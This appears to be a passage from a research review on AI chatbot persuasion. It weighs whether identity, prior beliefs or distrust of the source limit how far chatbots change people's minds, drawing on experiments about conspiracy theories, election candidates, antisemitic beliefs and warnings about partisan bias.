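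This seems to favour belief over identity, but Kahan has a possible reply. In *"Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm" (PMRP)*, he says that few people define themselves by an ideological group, and that political outlook is only a decent proxy for the groups they belong to. A man's opinion on gun control may be a better guide than his party to whether his friends are hunters. His opinion would then be the better measure of both identity and belief, and Yu and Opfer's comparison couldn't separate the two.

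### How distrust can look like bias

Distrust of the source can't explain why people misread the tables. The participants had to report what the data showed, and 75% is less than 84% whether or not they trusted the study. But outside such experiments, people rarely see the data. They hear a claim from a journalist, a campaigner or a chatbot, and have to decide how much to trust it.

Bayes' theorem shows how much can depend on this decision. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that a claim, X, is true, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. A source then tells her that X is false. The likelihood ratio is the chance that the source would deny X if it were true, divided by the chance that it would deny X if it were false. Her new opinion depends on how often she thinks the source is right:

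| How often she thinks the source is right | Likelihood ratio for X | Her new probability for X |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 50% (no better than guessing) | 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 | 0.86 |

In the last row, the source's denial makes her believe X more strongly, because she thinks the source is nearly always wrong. This is a backfire, but she has made no error of logic and has no stake in whether X is true.

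Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp worked out the general conditions under which the same evidence can rationally move people's beliefs in opposite directions in *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational* (2014). If two people disagree only about whether a claim is true and agree on how the evidence bears on it, Bayes' theorem requires their beliefs to move in the same direction. If they also disagree about something that affects what the evidence means, such as whether the source is honest, the same message can move them in opposite directions. Jern and colleagues also ran an experiment in which people's beliefs tended to move in the directions the theory predicted.

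The model may also help explain why backfire is so rare. People who think a source is uninformative will ignore its claims and keep their current beliefs. To move away from a claim, they have to think the source is wrong more often than chance. Many Republicans may ignore what a Democratic politician says about crime without thinking that his statements are usually false.

People also judge a source's accuracy by what it says. Suppose two people each think a source is equally likely to be 80% accurate or to be guessing. One thinks X is 60% likely to be true, and the other thinks it is 95% likely. When the source denies X, the first person's estimate of the chance that the source is accurate falls from 50% to 47%, while the second person's falls to 32%. If a researcher asked them both to rate the source, the second person would seem more biased, though both applied the same rule. In this example,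 it is correct to use existing beliefs to judge the source, even though doing so looks like confirmation bias.

Identity can still have an earlier effect, by influencing whom people trust. A man may distrust climate scientists because he has seen them make bad predictions, or because people like him distrust them. Kahan and colleagues regard trust in like-minded people as normally sensible, because nobody can check most of the science they depend on, and people find it easier to judge the knowledge of those who share their outlook. So distrust and identity aren't mutually exclusive explanations, but the distinction matters in practice because a persuader may be able to earn trust without asking anyone to leave their group.

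### What a persuader with better evidence should expect

If prior beliefs explain the resistance, better evidence should work on political subjects as it does on others. Someone who starts out nearly certain will need more of it, but each piece will shift their view, and a chatbot with more and stronger facts should keep moving them toward its position.

If people protect their identity in the way Kahan describes, stronger evidence should do little to persuade them on issues where their position signals which group they belong to. A persuader would do better to make the claim compatible with that identity, for example by presenting it as something a loyal conservative can believe. Kunda's milder version predicts that people resist only until they can no longer justify their view.

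Distrust sets a different kind of limit. Suppose a chatbot makes an apparently unanswerable case against X. The listener thinks an honest chatbot would make such a case only if X were false, but a chatbot built to push a political line would make it whether or not X were true. If she was 60% confident in X and thinks there is an 80% chance that the chatbot is honest, her confidence should fall to 23%. If she thinks there is only a 20% chance, it should fall to 55%. A stronger case won't lower her confidence further, since a dishonest chatbot could produce that too. Persuasion would level off as models improved, even if nobody were protecting an identity.

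The distrust account predicts that suspicious people should be persuaded much more by facts they can check for themselves than by assertions. Someone who has looked up a crime figure in an official table no longer has to trust the chatbot about that figure, though she may still wonder what it left out.

Some experiments have tested what happens when evidence becomes easier to follow. Gustafsson and colleagues gave British participants a table on whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms in German towns affected support for Islamic extremism. People read it more accurately when the result agreed with their ideology. They then saw the same problem again with help. Explaining how to do the calculation reduced the bias only slightly, but in a second experiment, adding the percentages to the table reduced it substantially. Yu and Opfer also made data easier to read, by drawing it as shaded lines of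 equal length. People answered correctly 75% more often than they did with tables, and the lines helped as much with unwelcome results as with welcome ones.

Clearer evidence doesn't always help so much. Gustafsson and colleagues describe an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which easier numbers left most of the bias in place, perhaps because people still had to work out the proportions themselves. Even when clearer evidence does reduce bias, the result doesn't rule out motivated reasoning. It fits the idea that people fall back on their beliefs when arithmetic is tiresome, but it also fits Kunda's view, because a clear table is harder to explain away. It does count against the idea that people can interpret any evidence to suit their side. And a person who reads a table correctly may still think the study behind it is wrong.

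To separate the effect of identity from the effect of distrust, researchers would have to vary one and hold the other fixed. Kahan's proposal to tell free-market sceptics that the remedy for climate change is a new technology could change both. It makes the science less threatening to them, but if the same scientists recommend the technology, the sceptics may also decide that those scientists are less hostile to business than they had thought, and trust them more. To hold trust fixed, researchers would need someone else to tell the sceptics about the remedy.

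Trust is easier to vary. One AI experiment did so by labelling ChatGPT as politically biased. A more exact test would let people watch a chatbot answer 50 factual questions unrelated to politics and get 40 right. The researchers would then ask how accurate people expect it to be on the disputed subject and how likely they think a claim is to be true, before having the chatbot deny the claim. Someone who starts at 60% and expects the chatbot to be right 80% of the time should lower their estimate to about 27%. If people lowered their estimates that far for claims about rents or road tolls but stopped at 50% for claims that signal membership of their group, neither their prior beliefs nor their stated distrust could explain the difference.

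## How far can AI move beliefs that people hold as part of who they are?

AI chatbots can change beliefs that people call very important to their worldview, though usually by a third to a half less than they change beliefs people care less about. Most of the evidence comes from conversations about conspiracy theories, but other experiments cover presidential candidates and prejudice against Jews.

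### Arguing with people about their own conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier attempts to debunk conspiracy theories had failed because the arguments were too general. Committed believers often know more about their theory than the sceptics they argue with, even if much of what they know is wrong. Two people can also believe the same theory for different reasons. If someone thinks the Moon landings were faked because the flag seemed to wave, a rebuttal about shadows doesn't address their reason.

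In their experiments, each participant described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and the evidence that had led them to it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo summarized the answers in one sentence, and the participant rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept people who gave a rating of at least 50 and randomly assigned them to discuss either their theory or an unrelated subject with the model. When the subject was the theory, the researchers gave the model the person's reasons and rating, and told it to "very effectively persuade" the person that the theory was wrong. The conversation had three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average. Participants knew they were talking to an AI. Afterwards, they rated the sentence again.

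In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who discussed their theory than in the control group. Just over a quarter of those who discussed their theory ended below 50, compared with 2% of the control group. In the second experiment, which was larger, belief fell by 12.3 points more than in the control group.

Some of these theories were about party politics. The effect was 10.6 points for theories about fraud in the 2020 presidential election and 11.8 points for theories about COVID-19. Both are a little below average, though the differences between topics could be due to chance. Stagnaro, Amsalem and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans’ Beliefs in Election Integrity*, also found that Republicans respond to evidence about elections.

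The exact figures from 2024 need some care because *Science* later issued an expression of concern about the paper. As Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues released corrected data on 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. In these data, the conversations still lowered belief by about 20% of its starting level. Brendan Nyhan, whose study of Iraq's weapons popularised the backfire effect, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

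### Taking the facts away

The 2024 experiments left open why the conversations worked. People might have trusted the AI because it seemed neutral, or relaxed because it was friendly, or given in to the sheer length of its answers. Costello and colleagues, in *Just the Facts*, tested these explanations by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. Their first experiment had 1,290 participants and eight versions:

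| Version | What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing: a close copy of the 2024 conversation | 10.9 |
| Inform only | Told the AI to give accurate information instead of persuading | 11.6 |
| Short answers | Told the AI to be as brief as it could while still persuading | 13.8 |
| Announced aim | Told participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
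| Debate | Told participants that they and the AI would be debating | 11.9 |
| General statement | Left the participant's own evidence out of the sentence they rated | 13.3 |
| Early rating | Asked for the first rating before participants set out their evidence | 10.3 |
| No facts | Told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts clearly differed from the baseline. In that version, the AI still told people their theory was false, but it relied on analogies, stories and appeals to feeling. In 91% of its opening messages, it asked people to think about those the events had affected, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. A typical claim was that the flag on the Moon had a rod along its top edge to hold it out.

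This experiment had no control group, so some of each fall would have happened anyway. In the second experiment, belief in the control group fell by 1.4 points. Subtracting that from both figures leaves about 9.5 points for the baseline and 2.4 for the version without facts. The instruction also removed several things at once, including reasoning and sources, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The experiment also couldn't reliably detect differences between versions smaller than about 6 or 7 points, so friendliness or apparent neutrality could have a smaller effect.

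Even so, the results fit poorly with the idea that people reject evidence because it threatens them. If threat were the main obstacle, a debate should have made people more defensive, and sympathy should have helped. But the debate did no detectable harm, and the version that only informed people worked as well as the baseline, with much less rapport-building.

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested with 955 people whether it mattered who seemed to be making the arguments. Belief fell by a similar amount whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert.

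### Beliefs that matter more to people

Before the conversation, participants in *Just the Facts* rated how important the theory was to their "personal beliefs or understanding of the world", from 0 to 8. In the first experiment, 320 people who saw evidence had rated it 6 or more (very to extremely important). Their belief fell by 8.0 points on average.

The second experiment, with 903 participants, gives a better estimate because it had a control group. Relative to that group, the full conversation lowered belief by 9.8 points among people who rated the belief's importance at 6 or more, and by 14.7 points among everyone else. Costello and colleagues tested whether importance weakened the effect and found no significant difference (p = 0.112). If importance made no difference, a pattern at least this strong would appear about one time in nine.

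A Bayesian test in *Just the Facts* favours no difference by about four to one, but a real difference is more likely than that suggests. The test compares no difference with an alternative in which differences of 20 points are unremarkable, so a difference of 2 or 3 points fits no difference better. In the second 2024 experiment, which had more participants, the effect shrank by 3.1 points for each standard deviation increase in the belief's importance, and chance would very rarely produce a result that large. The 2026 estimate is similar, at 2.4 points.

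The effect may be even smaller among people who gave their theory the highest importance rating. Costello and colleagues estimated an effect of 5.8 points for this group in the 2024 experiments, with a margin of error from almost zero to 11.4. A different method, which estimated effects for people with different combinations of traits, gave a typical figure of 9.7 for those who called their theory extremely important.

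*Just the Facts* also included a question closer to group loyalty, which was whether friends and relatives had told the participant that they agreed with the theory. Among the quarter of participants who reported the most agreement, the conversation lowered belief by 7.3 points, compared with about 13 in the whole sample. But across the full range of answers, the trend was too weak to rule out chance.

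In the second experiment, some participants read a single message from the AI, written in response to their reasons, instead of having a conversation. The supplement to *Just the Facts* shows how well each format worked on different people. In this table, low and high mean one standard deviation below and above the average, and the figures are points of belief relative to the control group:

| | Full conversation | Single message |
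|---|---|---|
| Low importance | 15.8 | 14.6 |
| High importance | 11.0 | 6.7 |
| Low agreement among friends and relatives | 14.3 | 13.3 |
| High agreement among friends and relatives | 10.7 | 6.0 |

A single message persuaded people nearly as well as a conversation when a theory mattered little to them, but less than two thirds as well when it mattered a lot. Kunda's account of motivated reasoning would predict this, because only a conversation lets the persuader rebut each new justification. The evidence is suggestive at best, however. The theory's importance to people and their agreement with it each clearly weakened the message's effect and didn't clearly weaken the conversation's, but this difference between the two formats could easily be due to chance.

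### Certainty and distrust

People who were almost certain of their theory moved about as far as people who only leaned towards it. In the second experiment, the effect was 14.1 points for people who started at about 66 and 12.3 points for those who started at about 96. Under the rule Kahan applied to Daphne and Rita, evidence that takes one person from 66% to 52% should take another from 96% only to 93%. The most confident believers moved about four times that far.

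They probably didn't give the evidence extra weight. A person who drags a slider to 96 probably doesn't mean they would bet on the theory at odds of 24 to 1. Much of what looks like near-certainty in a survey may be emphasis, and it seems to weaken quite easily.

Distrust of AI made a clearer difference. Costello and colleagues combined three experiments in which a total of 2,594 people had rated their trust in new AI technologies. The effect was about 11 points among people with low trust and 17.5 among people with high trust. This supports the argument that some apparent resistance comes from doubts about the source. People's trust in AI had little connection with how important the belief was to them, so distrust probably doesn't explain why important beliefs moved less.

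Party had a less consistent effect. In the second experiment, the full conversation moved Republicans 4.5 points less than it moved Democrats, though chance could explain the gap. The single message moved both equally. If Republicans had been defending their identity, they should have resisted the single message as much as the conversation.

People's general attitude to evidence mattered too. About 12 days after the conversation, participants in the first experiment of 2024 said how far they agreed with statements such as that their beliefs matter more than evidence against them. The effect was about 12 points among the less open-minded and 20 among the more open-minded. These questions came after the conversation, so a few people may have described themselves as open-minded because they had changed their minds. But even people who said they put belief before evidence changed their views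 substantially on average.

### Trump, Harris and other candidates

Supporting a presidential candidate is a better example of group membership than believing most conspiracy theories. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues asked 2,306 Americans before the 2024 election how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, then had them talk with a chatbot that argued for one of the two. Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* reports that the chatbots slightly strengthened the views of people who already favoured the candidate being argued for and had a larger effect on people who opposed that candidate.

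Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. That is roughly four times the average effect of the political advertisements researchers tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. The pro-Trump chatbot also moved likely Harris voters towards Trump, but by less.

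Opponents moved towards the other side's candidate even in the run-up to a bitterly contested election, which seems to count against identity protection. They also moved more than supporters did, although strong loyalty ought to make them harder to move. This difference is less telling, because supporters had little room to move on the scale.

Trump voters moved much less on Harris than people do on policies that few hold strong views about. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, one open conversation about basic income moved other Americans' attitudes by half a step on a five-point scale, or about 12 points out of 100. The Trump voters moved about a third as far.

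Party loyalty may explain some of this gap. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that people in all three countries Lin and colleagues studied moved towards the candidate they liked less. Before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opponents by about 10 points, nearly as far as the conversation about basic income did, even though Canadians and Poles have party loyalties too. American loyalties may be stronger, but Americans had also been hearing about Trump for nine years, so a chatbot could tell them little that was new. They may have been like Kahan's Ron, who had already read the climate study.

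To separate party loyalty from familiarity with a candidate, researchers could have a chatbot argue for an unknown local candidate and tell half the participants that the candidate belongs to the party they oppose. The results would still be hard to interpret, because participants can reasonably infer from a party label what the candidate would do in office.

### Prejudice

A belief can also justify hostility to another group. For *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited 1,224 American adults who believed at least one of six conspiracy theories about Jews. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued against the theory with some of them and discussed working from home with a control group. The argument lowered belief by 13.1 points relative to the control group, about as much as in the earlier work on conspiracy theories in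 general.

The reasons people gave varied widely. Of the claims made in support of the Great Replacement, the theory that Jews are plotting to replace white Christians with other groups, 60% were each made by only one participant. A prewritten rebuttal would not have addressed most of them.

Participants' party made no significant difference to the effect, but their initial view of Jews did. The conversation worked less well on people who began with the least favourable view, and on the quarter of participants who believed most strongly in the six theories overall. This fits the pattern for how important a belief is to someone, in which the most committed people change their beliefs less than others but still change them.

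Rabb and colleagues also asked participants how favourably they saw Jews. On average the conversation made no clear difference, perhaps because most participants already had a favourable view. Among the 266 who didn't, it raised ratings by 7.3 points relative to control. Kunda's account can explain this rise, since the chatbot had removed one of their justifications for disliking Jews. If they had believed the theory only because they disliked Jews, losing it should not have changed their dislike.

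In *Human-AI dialogue research*, Rand, Pennycook and Costello list the same team's trials on other subjects, including some in which conversations with AI improved attitudes towards Muslims and eased parents' concerns about the HPV vaccine, and one on climate scepticism. But a parent's worry about a vaccine may have nothing to do with identity. Trials on these subjects test whether identity limits persuasion only if they compare people for whom the belief signals group membership with people for whom it doesn't.

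### Is an important belief an identity?

The strongest objection to this evidence is that it may not concern identity at all. In an early version of the 2024 paper, Costello and colleagues described some participants' beliefs as "of great importance to their identities". The published abstract calls them "deeply entrenched" instead. The later wording is safer because the researchers asked how important the conspiracy theory was to a person's beliefs or understanding of the world, but didn't ask what it meant for the person's place in a group.

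How important a belief is to someone's worldview doesn't show whether giving it up would hurt their relationships. Someone may think that hidden evidence of aliens is the most important fact in the world and know nobody else who cares, while a loyal Republican may say that election fraud is a minor part of his worldview and still lose friends if he denies it happened. The question about friends and relatives is closer to what Kahan had in mind, but people can agree about a theory without punishing anyone who drops it. A better question would be whether the people a participant cares about would think less of them for changing their mind.

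The conversations were also private, so participants faced none of the social penalties that threaten Kahan's barber. Some evidence suggests that the change would persist around other people. In the second experiment of 2024, people who had discussed their theory with the AI became more willing to ignore or argue with others who believed it, and to unfollow social media accounts that promoted it. But these were only intentions, and telling a researcher that you would argue with a fellow believer is much easier than doing it.

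### Are participants just being polite?

People in experiments sometimes give the answer they think the researcher wants, which psychologists call a demand effect. A participant who has just spent eight minutes with an AI that argues against their theory can easily guess that the researcher wants them to say they believe it less.

Rabb and colleagues tested for this with a third group, who read only that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory, with no arguments against it. This group had as much reason as anyone to give the approved answer, but the full conversation lowered belief by 9.3 points more than the message did. The message alone therefore accounts for about 4 of the 13 points. *Just the Facts* reports a similar result. When the AI told people plainly that their theory was false but used no facts, belief fell by only 3.8 points.

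Telling participants what the AI was trying to do also made little difference. If they had mainly wanted to please the researchers, knowing the aim should have increased the effect, but their belief fell slightly less. Participants in the experiments by Lin and colleagues also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

None of this fully removes the problem. A person who has lost an argument on the facts may feel more pressure to concede than someone who has only met with disapproval. But in the first experiment of 2024, belief was still lower two months later, and politeness towards a chatbot is unlikely to last that long.

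### The believers who don't take part

Participants in these experiments were mostly Americans who take online surveys for money. Many of the most committed believers probably don't take such surveys, particularly those who distrust universities. Costello and colleagues say they don't know whether the conversations would work on people who belong to conspiracy groups or go to their events. These people's friendships are the most likely to depend on the belief.

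Self-selection is less of a concern because people signed up without knowing the studies were about conspiracy theories, and few left once they found out. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, 18 of 354 people dropped out of the full conversation, compared with 3 of 367 who received the single message. When the researchers assumed that none of those who left had changed their minds, the effect of the conversation fell only from 13.2 points to 12.5.

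The people who took part were also willing to type out their reasons and read the replies. Outside an experiment, a believer can close the chat window. An effect of 10 points among committed believers therefore applies to those who are in a conversation, and doesn't show how many would start one.

### A wall or a discount?

AI still moved beliefs in every large group of people strongly attached to their beliefs that researchers examined, whether they sorted people by the importance of the belief, the agreement of friends or the strength of prejudice. This suggests that identity doesn't block persuasion completely. Only the estimate for people who gave the highest possible rating for importance is nearly compatible with no effect, and its margin of error is wide. Identity may still block persuasion among activists whom nobody has tested.

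Identity may still make a difference. In several experiments, important beliefs moved less, usually a third to a half less, and the people with the most antisemitic views moved less than others. So attachment to a belief seems to weaken persuasion. It is unclear how much of this effect comes from group loyalty, since people who care about a theory may also know more arguments for it or have heard more of the replies to them.

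Identity-protective reasoning would limit a chatbot that keeps improving much less if it only reduced the chatbot's effect than if it blocked persuasion entirely. Suppose a better chatbot raised the effect on beliefs of little importance from 15 points to 21. If the effect on important beliefs stayed a third smaller, it would rise from 10 points to 14. The size of that reduction could also change as chatbots improve. It might shrink if committed believers run out of justifications, as Kunda's account suggests, or grow if those who are still unpersuaded decide that anything so convincing must be a trick.

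## Does persuasion weaken when the AI itself looks partisan?

Chatbots persuade people less when they seem to favour the other party, but in the main experiment on this question, nearly three quarters of the change in belief remained. The evidence so far has mostly been about whether people resist what a chatbot tells them, but they may also resist because of which side it seems to be on, even when the claim doesn't threaten their own.

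### Warning people that ChatGPT is biased

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six popular beliefs that most academic economists reject:

- a government in financial difficulty should cut its spending, as a household would
- rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing
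- every job an immigrant takes is one less for a citizen
- trade deficits cost the country factories and jobs
- tax cuts pay for themselves
- buying American-made goods makes the country wealthier

They chose the six so that they wouldn't all suit one party. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 4, then had a three-round conversation about one of their beliefs with GPT-4.1, a model behind ChatGPT. The researchers instructed it to argue for the economists' view without inventing evidence. Just before the conversation, each participant saw one of four screens:

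| What participants saw | Persuasion lost, compared with the blank screen (steps on the 0–4 scale) |
|---|---|
| A blank waiting screen | – |
| A note that AI can be biased and that companies try to correct this | 0.03 |
| A warning that ChatGPT's training data leans towards the other party | 0.27 |
| A similar warning, plus the other party's links with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive | 0.34 |

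In the last group, Republicans read that Altman had donated to Joe Biden's campaign and had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler. They also saw a photograph of him with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and saw a photograph of him with Trump.

Agreement fell by an average of 1.20 steps after the blank screen and 0.86 steps after the strongest warning, a drop 28% smaller (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The share of people who completely reversed their view, by dropping the belief or switching to the economists' side, fell from 34% to 22%. The general note about bias made no detectable difference.

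People in every group talked with ChatGPT about their belief, so the 28% is a share of the total change from before to after, part of which was probably regression to the mean. If regression accounted for 0.2 steps in both groups, the warning reduced the persuasive effect from 1.00 to 0.66 steps, a loss of 34%. The true loss may therefore be somewhat larger than 28%, but most of the effect remained even though people had read the warning moments earlier.

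### Party loyalty or ordinary caution?

DiGiuseppe and Robison also had a language model compare the conversations in pairs and judge which participant was more argumentative and, separately, which was more dismissive. People who had seen the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, but weren't clearly more dismissive. DiGiuseppe and Robison think this fits motivated reasoning best, because people who had dismissed ChatGPT would have had no reason to make the effort.

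Their other results fit that explanation less well. If party loyalty made people argue, the warning should have affected strong partisans most, but they didn't react detectably more than weak ones. People who were more hostile to the other party, measured partly by whether they'd want to stop seeing a friend who turned out to support it, didn't react detectably more than less hostile people either. The warnings also reduced persuasion whether or not the belief suited the participant's own party. For example, a warning about liberal bias still seems to make a Republican who supports rent control harder to persuade, even though he isn't defending a Republican position.

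With only about 500 people in each group, the experiment could have missed modest differences. But these results look more like ordinary caution about a slanted source. Caution can also make people argue, because they examine claims more closely when they doubt the source. A fifth group, told that ChatGPT leaned towards their own party, could have helped to show which explanation is right. That warning should also have weakened persuasion if people dislike bias of any kind, but not if they were reacting against the other party.

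### When a party leader disagrees

Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand found that party loyalty didn't make people less receptive to arguments, though they had expected it to. Rand and Tappin describe the experiment in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?* In September 2021, more than 5,000 Trump and Biden voters gave their opinions on five of 24 policies. Before answering, they saw their leader's position, an argument against that position, both, or neither. For example, some Trump voters read that a Senate report had found that waterboarding rarely produced reliable intelligence, and some of them also learned that Trump supported waterboarding.

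In Tappin, Berinsky and Rand's (2023) experiment, people's views moved towards their leader's position when they learned it, and also towards an opposing argument when they read one. The argument moved their views by a similar amount whether or not they knew that their leader disagreed with it. Brailey and Kelly (2024) reanalysed the experiment in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)* and found that the result held up.

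The two experiments gave people different kinds of information, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. A warning about ChatGPT's training data is a reason to doubt ChatGPT, but Trump's support for waterboarding is not a reason to doubt the Senate report. In Bayesian terms, the leader's position changes a person's starting odds, and the warning changes how much the argument should shift those odds. Suppose an argument doubles the odds that a policy is good, taking someone from 50% to 67%. If her leader's opposition has already lowered her to 33%, the same argument brings her to 50%, also a 17-point rise. But if she starts at 50% and distrusts the source, so that the argument multiplies her odds by only 1.5, she rises to 60%.

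The format may matter too. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand's participants read a paragraph and had nobody to argue with. *Research finds Americans are more receptive to counter-partisan messages than previously thought* (2023) adds that participants saw their leaders' positions without the justifications that partisan media usually supply. A Trump voter who had heard a rebuttal of the Senate report might have given the report less weight.

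Research on human messengers also suggests that the source matters. In experiments on COVID-19 messages, *Endorsements vs. information* found that endorsements from partisan figures often made people less willing to be vaccinated, and that endorsement by Trump divided people. Expert guidance and non-partisan information often helped and were rarely divisive.

However, a messenger's party seems to affect trust more than it affects opinion. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* measured support for cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. On scales from 0 to 10, Republicans trusted a Republican messenger 1.03 points more than a Democratic one, but their support for the idea was only 0.37 points higher. Among Democrats, the gaps were 1.26 points for trust and 0.41 for support.

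A speaker can also lose influence without belonging to a party. In *Disagreement Spillovers* (2024), people who disagreed with a speaker about abortion were less inclined to follow the speaker's view on a Pacific trade agreement. This happened even when they read that the speaker had no party affiliation, and the effect was large among independents. If the same is true of chatbots, one that never mentions a party could still lose credibility on trade with users who disagree with its answer about abortion.

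People can also infer a chatbot's side from its arguments. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that people were about 6 percentage points less likely to move towards a model's position when the model argued against their party. Its researchers had predicted no difference. The result can't show whether people resisted the argument or the model that made it, because both favoured the other side.

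### Labels and warnings about motive

Laws on AI disclosure mostly require companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, which does little to reduce persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message about one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average, and the effect did not differ significantly between people told that an AI had written the message and people told that a human expert had. Party made no difference either. The researchers avoided polarised subjects, so the result doesn't show how a label would work on an issue like abortion.

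In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested the effect of a label identifying a chatbot as AI. The chatbot argued for a campaign's policy in live conversations with 1,500 British adults. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no label and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent one. The label gave people little new information, since at least 98% of each group knew they had talked with an AI.

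A third group saw the same label and also read the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it had to argue for and an order to hide its aim. Their support rose by only 6.3 points. They argued back more and found the chatbot more manipulative, but they weren't significantly angrier. The disclosure reduced the chatbot's influence about equally among people who had previously supported the policy and those who had opposed it, which would be unexpected if they were defending their existing views.

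A much vaguer warning can also reduce persuasion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told people that chatbots can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively. In their first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with xAI's Grok 4.5, including whether the country would have fewer problems with more emphasis on traditional family ties. Across both experiments, the warnings reduced attitude change by 48% (confidence interval 37% to 60%). Some participants in the second experiment also learned which position the chatbot would argue for, but this gave no clear extra protection.

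In absolute terms, the warnings reduced the average shift by only about 2 points on a 100-point scale, because the chatbots hadn't moved people very far on many of the topics. Trust in AI in general fell by less than a point, which could be chance. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) similarly found that a 15-minute exercise, in which people played the part of a language model being trained, made them less susceptible to persuasive AI without changing how much they trusted AI.

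These warnings didn't mention either party, so a chatbot can lose influence without looking partisan. People seem to react more to a warning about someone's motive than to one about possible error. Orchinik and Rand's warning, which suggested that somebody might be using the chatbot to manipulate people, reduced the chatbot's influence. People ignored DiGiuseppe and Robison's general note, which described bias as a flaw that companies were trying to fix. The experiments differed in topic and design, so this comparison is only suggestive.

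In contrast, Costello and colleagues found that telling conspiracy believers that the AI would try to change their minds made little difference to how much it persuaded them. Their experiment could have missed a modest loss of persuasion. But warnings may also matter less when the question is factual and the evidence is mostly on one side, because people can be convinced by evidence even when they know the AI is trying to persuade them. Orchinik and Rand say that their own warnings may work differently on conspiracy theories.

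### Do Americans think chatbots are partisan?

Many Americans distrust chatbots on politics, but the distrust doesn't yet follow party lines closely. In a poll described in Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact check*, about half of voters thought AI tools were biased, and 40% of those, or about a fifth of all voters, thought the bias was liberal. 660 AM The Answer's *Poll: Most Americans don't trust AI for news* (2026) reports that 57% of voters had little or no trust in AI to give accurate and unbiased information.

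Republicans and Democrats differ little in their willingness to use chatbots for politics. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) found that 59% of Republicans and 63% of Democrats were uncomfortable with using one to help choose a candidate. In Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, 17% of people planning to vote Republican and 15% of those planning to vote Democratic said they were likely to ask a chatbot about politics.

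The parties show signs of a split, though. Among DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants who saw no warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party. Conservative politicians and media encourage this view. Trump has signed an order against "woke AI" in the federal government, and Macias (2026), in *The AI you use every day is biased*, told Fox News readers that AI systems tend to lean left, much as the experiment's warning did. Democrats have more reason to distrust the companies, several of which have courted the Trump administration. In a poll reported by The Washington Times (2026), 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had improved over the past year. Two years earlier, the parties had viewed AI companies about equally favorably.

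### If each party trusts its own AI

Chatbots branded as conservative don't always give conservative answers. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes a test of seven chatbots on two political quizzes. Arya, from the conservative social network Gab, scored as the most conservative, though it gave inconsistent answers to 42.5% of the questions. Truth Search, from Trump's Truth Social, cited conservative outlets but scored as left-leaning on both quizzes. Grok had moved to the right on one quiz but scored as an "establishment liberal" on the other. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows* describes a later test in which even Arya often gave left-leaning answers.

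Most people still share the same few products. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 44% of American adults use ChatGPT. But ChatGPT's answers vary slightly between users. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton researchers had 160 users ask their own accounts the same election questions with the memory feature on and off. With memory on, the answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 SD, a small and preliminary figure. ChatGPT recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote.

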